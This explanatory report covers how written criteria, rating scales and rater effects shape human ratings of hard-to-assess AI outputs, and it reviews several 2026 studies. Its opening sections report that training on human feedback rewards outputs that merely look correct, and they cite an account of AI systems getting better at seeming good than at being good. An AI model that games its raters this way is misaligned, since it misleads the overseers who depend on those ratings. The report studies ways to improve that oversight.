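# How criteria, rating scales and timing affect human ratings of hard-to-assess AI outputs

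## What makes an output hard to assess, and how ratings go wrong

AI developers and researchers ask people to rate AI outputs, but some outputs, such as research proposals, long arguments and expert advice, are hard to assess because raters cannot reliably check their quality, even with effort. For example, a rater might have to choose between two AI-written plans for testing whether a tutoring scheme helps weak readers. Plan A is to take the pupils with the lowest scores on a September reading test, tutor a random half of them, and compare the two halves in June. Plan B is to tutor all the low scorers and compare their gains with their classmates'. Plan B is longer, better written and has more statistics, but it also has a flaw that many readers would miss. A very low score is partly the result of a bad day, so the lowest scorers tend to gain more than their classmates on a second test even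 without tutoring (regression to the mean). Under Plan B, that extra gain would look like an effect of the tutoring.

Suppose the rater prefers plan B, but it is the worse plan in true quality, meaning how good a plan is by a standard independent of the rating. Nobody could detect the mistake from the rating alone. Whoever set up the task made choices that might have changed the rating. They could have given the rater written criteria, including one about comparison groups, or asked for a score out of ten instead of a choice. They also decided when the rater would learn things such as which laboratory's system wrote which plan.

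Detection and framing effects both matter when comparing such choices. Detection is how reliably ratings place a better output above a worse one. Measuring it requires two outputs that differ in quality by a known amount, so experimenters sometimes introduce the difference themselves. A framing effect is the change in an output's rating when the content stays the same and only the frame changes, where the frame is accompanying information such as the output's source or reputation. It can be measured by presenting one output under two labels, without knowing how good the output is. A design can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, raters who give every output a seven show no framing effect, but their ratings also can't detect differences in quality.

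### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A research plan is harder to rate than a piece of arithmetic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea from the AI researcher Jan Leike. (They work at the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper or saying what objects appear in a photograph, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

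The photograph shows that fuzziness, or the lack of clear criteria, does little harm by itself. People recognise buses even though hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. The trouble comes from a narrower class that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These also lack clear criteria, but people's judgements of the results are "systematically flawed", meaning that they err in a regular way. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

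Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing. Raters of AI outputs usually can't, at least not in time to change the rating. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that missing feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy, because for some tasks nobody can safely try the output, see what happens and update. In the tutoring case, somebody could safely run plan B, but the flaw would carry through to the result, which would still look encouraging.

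Whether a judgment is "systematically flawed" depends on the judge as well as the task. A statistician would probably see the problem with plan B in a minute. Bowkis and colleagues include a category for tasks that are easy for experts to supervise but hard for non-experts. They recommend using these tasks in experiments because the expert's verdict can stand in for the truth. They also suggest research problems whose answers are known but which the AI system has not seen. Neither proposal covers the outputs that worry them most, which are those that experts also get wrong. No experiment can score raters on those outputs today, so researchers have to extrapolate from cases where somebody knew the answer. The paper presents an argument and includes no measurements of raters. The aether example shows that a whole field can be wrong together, but not how often that happens.

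"Hard to assess" also covers more than "fuzzy". A long proof is a crisp object, but a rater without the training cannot check it.

### What people use the ratings for

Human ratings are used to evaluate AI systems (for example, to judge which of two systems writes better plans) and to train them. In the most common form of training on human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the AI system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that human judgements enter every stage of this work, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems.

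A rating error does more harm in training than in evaluation. If raters tend to prefer plans like plan B, an evaluation only reports the wrong winner, whereas training on the same preferences produces a system that writes more plans like plan B. Training on human feedback favours work that appears correct to human judges, an effect Bowkis and colleagues call optimisation pressure. The errors that remain are therefore the ones those judges tend to miss.

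Some testimony suggests that this already happens. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own use, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that AI systems seem to improve faster at making outputs look good than at making them good, especially where checking is hard. He often believed that a project was going well and later found that it was not. He notes that this is one user's experience with difficult tasks. He attributes the problem to poor grading of hard-to-check work in training, but cannot demonstrate this. He gave about 70% odds that the exact behaviour he saw would shrink greatly within a year, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

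### Noise, bias and missing expertise

Perhaps the rater who chose plan B was tired and would have chosen plan A the next morning. This is random error, or noise, and another rater's error is as likely to go the other way. Alternatively, she and most other raters may favour polished outputs. This is systematic error, or bias, and it pushes many ratings in the same direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives an example, citing earlier research for the claim that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when such outputs make them less sceptical.

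A rater may also lack the expertise to judge an output, for example because she has never heard of regression to the mean. Raters who can't see the difference between two plans still have to answer, and they are likely to fall back on what they can see, such as length, tone or the name at the top, which biases their ratings. Lack of expertise need not cause bias if raters choose at random, but they seldom do. Their reliance on visible features is one reason to expect frames to affect ratings more when outputs are hard to assess.

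Whether a rater's error counts as noise or bias depends on whose ratings are pooled. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI, lists idiosyncratic priors among the causes of systematic error, along with limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. An idiosyncratic prior, such as a dislike of randomised trials, biases one rater's ratings systematically, but it is mostly noise in the pooled ratings of fifty people whose priors are unrelated.

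### Agreement and correctness

When nobody knows the true quality, researchers often report how well raters agree. A common statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual proportions of answers but assigned them at random. If two raters judge the same 100 pairs of plans, each picks the left-hand plan half the time, and they agree on 85 pairs, then p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7, which most researchers would consider respectable.

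The formula for kappa doesn't include the correct answers, so kappa would still be 0.7 if the answer key were reversed. On the 85 pairs where the raters agree, both could be right or both wrong; on the other 15, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, and their high agreement could reflect a shared preference for polish. Disagreement is more informative because it proves that at least one rater is wrong. If two raters agree on only half of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

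How much does agreement reveal in practice? Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters whom they recruited online, on 3,957 items with known answers. The items included factual questions, reasoning problems, and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone or planning something unsafe. A vote among three unassisted raters gave the right answer on 62.5% of items. The researchers then asked whether agreement within a panel separated its right answers from its wrong ones, using a measure called AUROC. Pick at random one item that the panel got right and one that it got wrong: AUROC is the chance that agreement was higher on the first, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Panel agreement scored 0.64. (For comparison, two AI models' stated confidence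 in their own answers scored 0.73 and 0.68.)

So agreement carried a little information. Three raters can agree only to a few different degrees, which limits how finely their agreement can sort items, and a larger panel might do better. The researchers also required every item to have a reliable answer key. We don't know whether agreement is a better or worse guide for research plans.

### A simple model of rating errors

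Averaging scores from more raters reduces random noise but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose one output is better than another by d in true quality. Each rater scores both, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. A framing effect, such as that of a famous name on the worse output, adds b to every score the worse output receives.

For one rater, the better output's lead is d − b on average. Two noisy scores go into that lead, so its standard deviation is s√2. Averaging over n raters leaves the mean where it was and divides the standard deviation by √n. The probability that the better output gets the higher average is therefore

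Φ( (d − b)√n / (s√2) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This probability is detection, in the model. With d = 0.5 and s = 1, so that the real difference is half the size of the noise in a single score, it takes these values:

| Push towards the worse output (b) | 1 rater | 9 raters | 100 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
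| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Without a frame, one rater does little better than chance at picking the better output, and nine raters do fairly well. When the frame favours the worse output by b = 0.8, which is more than the real difference d, one rater picks the better output 42% of the time and nine raters only 26% of the time. Adding raters makes the panel more likely to pick whichever output its members favour on average, which here is the worse one. If b is smaller than d, a large enough panel will still pick the better output, but it needs (d / (d − b))² times as many raters as an unbiased panel to be equally accurate. With b = 0.3, that is 6.25 times as many.

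Making raters more consistent doesn't solve the problem either. With b = 0.8, halving the noise, perhaps by training raters, lowers the nine-rater panel's figure from 0.26 to 0.10, yet anyone who looked only at consistency would record an improvement.

The formula so far assumes that raters perceive all of d. If a flaw is hidden, they may perceive only a fraction of d, and that fraction should replace d in the formula. If nobody notices plan B's flaw and nothing else favours either plan, a panel of any size has a 50% chance of picking plan A. If a frame also favours plan B by 0.1, the chance falls to 24% for a panel of a hundred raters.

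The model's most optimistic assumption is that noise is independent across raters. Raters who learned from the same textbook or share a habit of thought will misread the same outputs in the same way. On any one pair, a shared misreading has the same effect as b. Over many pairs, where the misreadings point in different directions, they produce a correlation r between raters' errors. A panel of n raters is then equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. At r = 0.2, nine raters are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than five. Even without a frame, detection in the example would level off at about 0.79.

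Designs that use different numbers of raters cannot be compared fairly on the accuracy of their votes. Differences in panel size nearly misled Shi and colleagues. On one set of factual questions, leftover early data gave their unassisted panels about seven responses per question, while panels that had help from an AI model had about three. The larger panels voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of the help until the researchers removed the old responses.

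The AI help seems to have pushed raters towards the model's own errors. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale, and made the final choice themselves. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items the model got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items the model got right. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish random assignment, so they treat the comparison as observational. Still, one would expect shifts this large in opposite directions if raters were relying on a common source.

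### Open questions about human supervision

The "systematic human error" part of UK AISI's agenda starts from a situation much like that of the two plans. An AI system produces outputs whose quality is knowable in principle, even if it is not apparent at the time. The raters know less about the task than the system does, and the developer trains the system on their judgements. UK AISI asks how to arrange the rating so that the system ends up producing good outputs. It breaks this into eight smaller research questions, without claiming to know the answers.

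UK AISI asks whether weighting judgements by raters' confidence, which can make a combined estimate more precise, would also improve the training of an AI system, and whether pooling many raters' weighted responses would help further. In the model above, this pooling reduces the noise, but it would reduce b only if the raters who resist the frame are also the confident ones. UK AISI also asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before they rate. The model gives no clear prediction here, because discussion can spread one person's insight about regression to the mean or the loudest person's mistake, and either way the raters' errors stop being independent.

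Another question in the agenda is whether people can tell which choices deserve more time, since longer reflection might improve each judgement but leaves time for fewer. (The best policy would give little time to both very easy and very hard choices.) The remaining questions are about what else could help raters judge. Non-experts can partly judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness; do AI systems give comparable signals? Would it help to let raters question the system? Do people ignore the advice of weaker AI assistants, or follow it slavishly? If one copy of the system attacks another copy's argument, can a listener tell which is right? Apart from asking for raters' confidence, none of the eight questions deals with written criteria or the rating scale.

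In their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback signals actually measure. They point to decades of research on judgement showing that an irrelevant third option changes people's preference between two others, that a first number pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring), and that people stop searching once they have found something good enough. They assume that the same effects distort the feedback used to train AI systems, which is plausible, but they say researchers have rarely applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text. For many of these questions, the nearest evidence comes from people who mark essays or review grant proposals.

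## How written criteria change what raters notice

People who mark essays usually work from a rubric, a written set of criteria that often describes what earns each score. A rubric for an argumentative essay might list ideas, organisation and word choice, and describe weak, middling and strong work on each. In holistic rating, the rater weighs all the criteria together and gives one overall score. In analytic rating, the rater scores each criterion separately, and the scores may be combined afterwards.

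Raters learn from a rubric which qualities count, what evidence to look for, how much of a quality earns a 4 instead of a 3, and sometimes how to combine the separate scores. Each of these can help them detect real differences in quality or mislead them.

### Choosing the criteria

Suppose the rater who preferred plan B for testing the tutoring scheme has never heard of regression to the mean. A criterion such as "the tutored and untutored pupils were alike before the tutoring" would give her the missing idea. She would still have to notice that the lowest scorers differ from their classmates, but she can read in plan B which pupils get the tutoring. An expert can write such a criterion once, and many non-experts can then apply it.

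Criteria can also cover requirements the user never stated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers, along with a rubric for each request written by people who hadn't seen the answers. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for instance, implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

In a small test, two people judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by an AI model. The gap suggests that the choice of criteria matters a great deal. But Zhang and colleagues describe no condition without a rubric, so the AI-written rubrics may have helped a little or done harm. The researchers also chose many of the pairs because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and a rubric has the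 most room to help in such cases. The "better" answer was the one people had preferred in earlier datasets, and preference is not quite the same as quality.

Experts who write criteria separately may not write the same ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics for open-ended business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two graders' rubrics differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. On one case, scores ranged from 0% to 100%, though the graders may also have read the answer differently. The graders later reviewed AI-written rubrics and found every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weak evidence that the AI-written rubrics were complete, because a grader who never thought of a criterion is unlikely to notice its absence from someone else's list.

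A rubric can also demand things that a good output should not contain. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives an example with AI raters. With six handwritten checks, the raters passed about 96% of correct technical reports and caught every flawed one. With twelve AI-written checks, they again caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones, mostly because the checks required content outside the reports' brief. Raters who reject nearly everything will catch every flaw, but their ratings can't place a correct report above a flawed one. With no rubric, the AI raters passed every correct report but also between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. The format of the handwritten checks, whether a checklist, a paragraph or a set of five-point scales, made little difference.

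In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compared criteria at several levels of detail, using health questions for which physicians had written rubrics. AI raters picked the better of two answers most often when they had criteria for the particular question. When they used five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, they often passed both answers, producing a tie. But the test was fairly easy. The better answers came from physicians, and the worse ones came from an AI model that was following rubrics for unrelated questions, so the worse answers would naturally miss criteria written for the question being tested.

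Dhole asks whether question-specific rubrics are useful to human users, but tests them only on AI raters. Most of the 2026 evidence on how such rubrics work for people therefore comes from the two raters in *RubricBench*.

### Looking for evidence

A rater with a list of criteria looks for particular things in an output. This helps when the criteria lead her to a flaw she would otherwise miss. It helps less when she can mark a criterion as met just because something is present. Given the criterion "uses appropriate statistics", a rater without statistical training may give one plan full marks because it has more statistics than another. She has then given points for a surface feature, but her score looks better justified than a vague preference for that plan would.

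A more demanding criterion might be, "What result would this plan produce if the tutoring did nothing?" To answer it for plan B, the rater has to think through what happens to low scorers on a second test. She may get it wrong, but she can't answer by counting statistical tests.

Detailed instructions seem to help some raters more than others. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 work by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples and named tools made human raters more accurate specifically when they lacked knowledge of the task. This is encouraging for hard-to-assess outputs, because their raters usually lack that knowledge.

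Detailed criteria also take up raters' attention. Huynh and colleagues, drawing on older research about complex tasks, suggest that rating gets harder when there are more criteria, when raters have to consider criteria together, and when the wording is ambiguous. A rater who spends ten minutes checking twenty criteria has an average of thirty seconds for each, which leaves no time to consider whether the plan as a whole makes sense.

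Some evidence for this last danger comes from AI raters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports Zhang's finding that, on tasks where completeness matters, AI raters that gave one overall judgement with a detailed rubric did better than those that checked small criteria one at a time, because splitting up the task can make it harder to see what the whole output lacks. Human raters might similarly fail to notice that the conclusion of a long argument doesn't follow when each paragraph is sound.

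### Describing the levels

If raters score "boundaries" from 1 to 5 without descriptions of the levels, each rater has to decide what a 3 means. Written descriptions are meant to give everyone the same standard, but they don't always succeed, even with experts.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI responses to invented messages about mental-health problems. Four AI systems each answered 90 messages, which varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the writer described it. The psychiatrists scored all 360 responses on eight criteria: severity of potential harm, likelihood of potential harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. They could see a description of every score level as they worked and did not know which system had written each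 response.

The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 on boundaries to 0.30 on active listening, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The ICC for the three psychiatrists' average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

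A low ICC can mean that raters disagree a lot or that the responses hardly differ. On the two harm scales, where 5 is the safest score, the psychiatrists' averages were between 3.9 and 4.8, so there may have been few differences to detect. But raters A and C disagreed a lot on the boundaries criterion, which covers how clearly a response explains the AI system's limits and recommends professional help. Rater A's average was 3.82 and rater C's was 2.13. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that rater A had scored 4.

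In interviews afterwards, rater C said that to get a high score, a response had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

The rubric allows both readings. It describes a 4 as a response that clearly states the system's role and recommends professional care where needed, and a 2 as one that lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that suggests seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI matches half of each description.

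Jafari and colleagues doubt that a better rubric or longer discussion would remove the disagreement. They think the psychiatrists hold different but defensible views of what an AI system should do, and that more discussion might only produce conformity. They are probably right that A and C would still disagree about how much a disclaimer matters. But the researchers did not try separate yes-or-no items (does the response say that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend help where needed?). These might let A and C agree on what the response contains and disagree only about how much each item should count.

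How much such gaps harm detection depends on whether the same rater scores both outputs being compared. If rater C scores both, C's strictness lowers both scores and doesn't change which is higher. But if rater A scores one and rater C the other, a gap of 1.69 points could easily decide which scores higher. Rater C also gave almost everything a 2 on boundaries, so those scores provide almost no information about which output is better.

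### A halo effect or a real link?

Analytic rating is useful only if each score adds separate information. The halo effect can prevent this, because a rater's general impression of an output influences their scores on criteria that should be judged separately. A rater who is impressed by plan B's writing may also give it higher scores for statistics and feasibility. The five scores then look like five reasons to prefer plan B, although the rater has only one, the quality of its writing.

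Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.914 between scores for severity and likelihood of harm. They take this as a sign that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of distinguishing the two. That could be a halo effect, but the rubric itself produces part of the correlation. A 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means the response has no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action. A response with nothing harmful in it should get a 5 on both.

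Harmless responses that score 5 on both scales can by themselves produce a high correlation between severity and likelihood. Suppose that 80% of responses are of this kind. Suppose also that severity and likelihood are unrelated among the remaining 20%, with the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally common on each scale. Over all the responses, each scale then has a variance of 1.25 and the covariance between them is 1, so the correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 even if the rater shows no halo effect.

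The scores for empathy and boundaries are better evidence of a halo effect. Their correlation was 0.90 for rater B but only 0.40 for rater A. Both psychiatrists rated the same responses, so if warm responses really did set better boundaries, one would expect rater A's scores to show it too. Perhaps rater A simply scored less consistently, but a general impression seems a likely explanation for at least some of rater B's pattern. (Rater C's correlation was 0.05, which is not very informative because C gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries.)

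Rater C's other scores don't fit a simple halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to every criterion. C gave the lowest average scores for empathy and boundaries but the highest on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues take the high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, but in their printed rubric, high scores mean less harm. If C used the scale as printed, C judged the responses to be less empathetic but safer than the other psychiatrists did.

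The researchers could separate the explanations by including one response with a severe but unlikely harm, such as a dangerous dose mentioned in a heavily hedged aside, and another with a mild but likely harm. If raters still gave matching scores on both scales, a halo effect would be the natural explanation. The researchers could also give each criterion to a different rater, so that one person's impression could not carry over from one score to another.

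### Combining the scores

A rubric can favour the worse output even if every score on it is fair. Here is how the two tutoring plans might do on five reasonable criteria, each scored from 0 to 5:

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear aim | 4 | 4 |
| Detail of the procedure | 3 | 5 |
| Range of statistical analysis | 2 | 5 |
| Ease of running it in a school | 3 | 4 |
| Quality of the writing | 3 | 5 |
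| **Total** | **15** | **23** |

Plan B scores eight points higher, although its flaw means it would show a benefit even if the tutoring did nothing. No criterion covers the comparison between tutored and untutored pupils, so the flaw doesn't lower its score.

If the rubric includes that criterion, and plan A gets a 5 on it and plan B a 0, the totals become 20 and 23, and plan B still wins. The rater has recorded the fatal flaw, but the points for detail, statistics and writing outweigh it. For plan A to win, the new criterion must count more than 1.6 times as much as each of the others. Alternatively, the rubric could include a rule that any plan with a 0 for its comparison fails, whatever its other scores, but then one mistaken 0 would fail a good plan.

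Real rubrics can have the same problem. Dhole reprints a physician-written rubric for answers to a woman who is in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Nine items earn up to 75 points in total, and five items subtract 10 points each. One of these five penalises advice to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck. Suppose an answer includes that advice but earns all the positive points except the 7 for suggestions about prolonged labour. It scores 68 − 10 = 58, or 77% of the maximum. A second answer covers only the transfer to a hospital and the warning signs, and gives no dangerous advice. It scores 46, or 61%, although many readers would consider it safer.

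Four of the nine positive items in this rubric reward getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility, and they account for 37 of the 75 points. The physicians may have wanted to give transfer that much weight, but overlap can also be unintentional. Dhole found that AI-written rubrics often counted the same idea more than once, for example by rewarding advice to transfer and separately penalising its absence.

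### Editing a rubric for essays and instructions

Huynh and colleagues tested several rubric edits to see which ones help, but they gave the edited rubrics only to AI raters and took the human scores from existing datasets.

The researchers used school essays from three of the eight tasks in one dataset. Trained raters had given the essays holistic scores, and a companion dataset has analytic scores for the same essays. The researchers also used five AI outputs for each of 50 instructions. Three experts had given each output a holistic score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction.

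Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, then scored the same texts. For holistic rating of essays, the researchers reduced the rubric's 10 to 18 sample essays to three: one strong, one middling and one weak. For analytic rating, they compared asking for all the scores in one request with asking for each criterion's score separately. They also tested separate requests with added background information and three examples.

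They measured agreement between human and AI scores with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of texts. It is 1 if they order all pairs the same way, and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs. These are some of the results for GPT-4o with analytic rubrics:

| Texts and criterion | All criteria in one request | Separate requests | Separate requests, context and examples |
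| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay task 1, word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essay task 4, content | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| Essay task 6, language | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Instructions, yes-or-no questions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |

Adding context and examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on every essay criterion, though by very different amounts. The results for Llama were mixed. Compared with separate requests alone, adding context and examples significantly lowered Llama's agreement with human raters on three of five criteria in the first essay task. In the sixth task, it raised agreement on all four criteria, but only two of the increases were significant.

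Asking each question in a separate request made the biggest difference for the yes-or-no questions. When the AI models answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early judgement influenced the later ones, which would resemble a halo effect in human raters. But GPT-4o did better on some essay criteria with a single request.

Cutting the sample essays from the holistic rubrics had small and mixed effects. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first essay task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the fourth, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the sixth. The researchers point out that the examples for the first and fourth tasks came with explanations of their scores, so cutting the examples removed those explanations too. Adding three examples to the instructions, which originally had none, raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.536 to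 0.585 and Llama's from 0.470 to 0.578, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Analytic rubrics did not consistently beat holistic ones. On the instructions, GPT-4o agreed more closely with people when it gave one overall score (0.536) than when it answered the separate questions, even in separate requests (0.464). Huynh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because scoring by the share of "yes" answers treats every part of an instruction as equally important. For essays they used a stricter rule, Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. By that rule, plan B beats plan A on the five original criteria, but neither plan wins once the criterion about comparison groups is added.

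The study does contain one result about human raters. The experts' holistic scores for the instructions agreed with their own yes-or-no answers at a tau of only about 0.53. So the same people, judging the same AI outputs, ordered them rather differently under two rubrics that were meant to measure the same thing. For the essays, the holistic and analytic scores agreed at 0.59 to 0.68, but different people gave them and the two rubrics had different criteria. (One of them tells raters to ignore spelling and grammar conventions, for instance, while the other scores them.)

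None of these figures measures detection, because an AI model can also agree more with people by copying their mistakes. People did not see the edits, so the edits might not help them.

### Training raters

Organisations often train raters as well as giving them a rubric. In personnel research, frame-of-reference training has people practise scoring sample cases and compare their scores with a shared standard. Before their study, Jafari and colleagues held a similar 90-minute session in which the psychiatrists reviewed the scales, discussed what the levels meant, scored practice responses and talked through their differences. The large gaps described above remained. The session may still have helped, but we can't tell because nobody rated without it.

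Training raters is also easy to confuse with selecting them. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), researchers gave several teams of human annotators a pilot test in each domain and kept the most accurate team. They then reviewed the team's errors and clarified the guidelines for cases that repeatedly caused problems. The chosen teams scored above 90% on the pilot before this review, so the figure shows the value of selecting good raters, not of training them.

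Training can also make raters more consistent without making them more accurate, for instance if the trainer teaches everyone to reward plans with more statistics. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar effect with AI raters, after using an AI editor to clarify the parts of a rubric on which a panel of them disagreed most. Afterwards the AI raters agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

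### Rating with and without a rubric

The most direct test would randomly assign people to score outputs with or without a rubric, then count how often each group scored the better output higher. None of the 2026 studies in this section did that with human raters, and direct tests on AI outputs seem rare.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) provides a closer comparison for AI raters. Four AI models each recommended drug treatments for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, once from the patient's details alone and once with reference documents based on clinical guidelines, which should have improved the recommendations. The same models then rated every recommendation twice, with and without a rubric for that particular patient, on seven questions such as whether the dose was appropriate and whether the treatment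 suited the patient's other illnesses. Three senior diabetologists had checked the rubrics.

Average scores on the seven questions ranged from 74 to 78 out of 100 without a rubric and from 27 to 66 with one. With the rubric, the score gap between recommendations made with and without the reference documents also grew from 10–17 points to 20–72 points, becoming 1.76 to 5.10 times as large depending on the question.

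The average fell most on a question about cost, from 77 to 27. Answering it properly required knowing the reimbursement rules of Korean health insurance. The AI raters had apparently given high marks without knowing these rules, and a human rater working outside their field might well do the same.

Scores were also more spread out with the rubric, so the wider gap in points doesn't necessarily mean better detection. The range covering the middle half of the scores was 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide as without the rubric, although some of that spread comes from the wider gap itself. The scoring method also changed, because with the rubric the AI raters gave each required element 0, 1 or 2 points and the researchers added these up, while without it the raters gave a single score out of 100. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the criteria from that of the scoring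 method.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. The researchers built the rubrics and the reference documents around the same clinical criteria, so the supposedly better recommendations were likely to contain exactly what the rubrics rewarded. A recommendation that was better for some other reason might not have been rated any higher. An experiment testing whether a rubric helps people recognise quality would need outputs whose advantage doesn't come from the criteria used to write the rubric.

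## How the rating scale reveals or hides differences

A rater may notice that one research plan is better than another and still give both the same score. Roughly speaking, she forms an impression of each plan's quality, decides what each point on the scale stands for, and picks the point that fits best. If the scale has few points, she may have to give the same score to plans she thinks differ in quality. If the points have vague labels, such as "good" and "very good", she has to guess where one stops and the next begins. Some raters give nearly everything a high score, which leaves little room to separate the best outputs from decent ones. Raters also draw the lines between levels in different places, as two of the psychiatrists did when they rated AI responses.

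### Two outputs in the same bin

Suppose two plans have true qualities of 6.2 and 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Raters use a five-point scale on which each point covers two units of quality, so a 3 covers 4 to 6 and a 4 covers 6 to 8. If raters perceived quality perfectly, they would all give both plans a 4, and adding more raters would not reveal the difference.

Oddly, noise helps. Suppose that each rater's impression is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker plan is close to the lower edge of its bin, so impressions of it drop below 6 more often. The scores then look like this:

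| Score | Plan with quality 6.2 | Plan with quality 6.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | under 1% |
| 3 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 | 4% | 12% |
| **Average score** | **3.60** | **3.90** |

The averages differ by 0.30 points. Each point covers two units, so this matches the true difference of 0.6 units. But a single rater who scores both plans puts them in the right order only about 40% of the time, puts them in the wrong order 15% of the time, and gives them the same score 45% of the time. With 25 raters, the better plan has the higher average about 97% of the time, if a coin toss settles any ties.

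How much would a finer scale help? When the bins are no wider than about twice the noise, and the outputs are not near either end of the scale, a scale with bins of width w needs roughly

1 + w² / (12s²)

times as many raters as a perfectly fine scale, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. In this example, five points require about 33% more raters, ten points about 8% more, and a hundred points almost no more. So most of the benefit comes from the first few extra points, and only if raters can use them consistently.

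Coarse scales lose the most information when raters are accurate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a single rater gives the two plans the same score 84% of the time, although her impressions put them in the right order 98% of the time. The plans' average scores differ by 0.16 points, about half the true gap.

The difference in ratings also depends on where the boundaries between bins fall. Perfect raters would rate plans with qualities of 5.8 and 6.4 one point apart, at 3 and 4, even though the true gap is the same 0.6.

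The scale can hide differences between very good plans, because even a rater who is extremely impressed can't give more than a 5. With the original noise, plans with qualities of 8.6 and 9.2 get average scores of 4.72 and 4.88. The gap in scores is about half what it was in the middle of the scale, and detecting the difference takes about 60% more raters than it did for the plans at 6.2 and 6.8. A scale written for mediocre outputs can develop this problem as AI systems improve. Splitting "excellent" into two levels might fix it, but adding points at the bottom won't.

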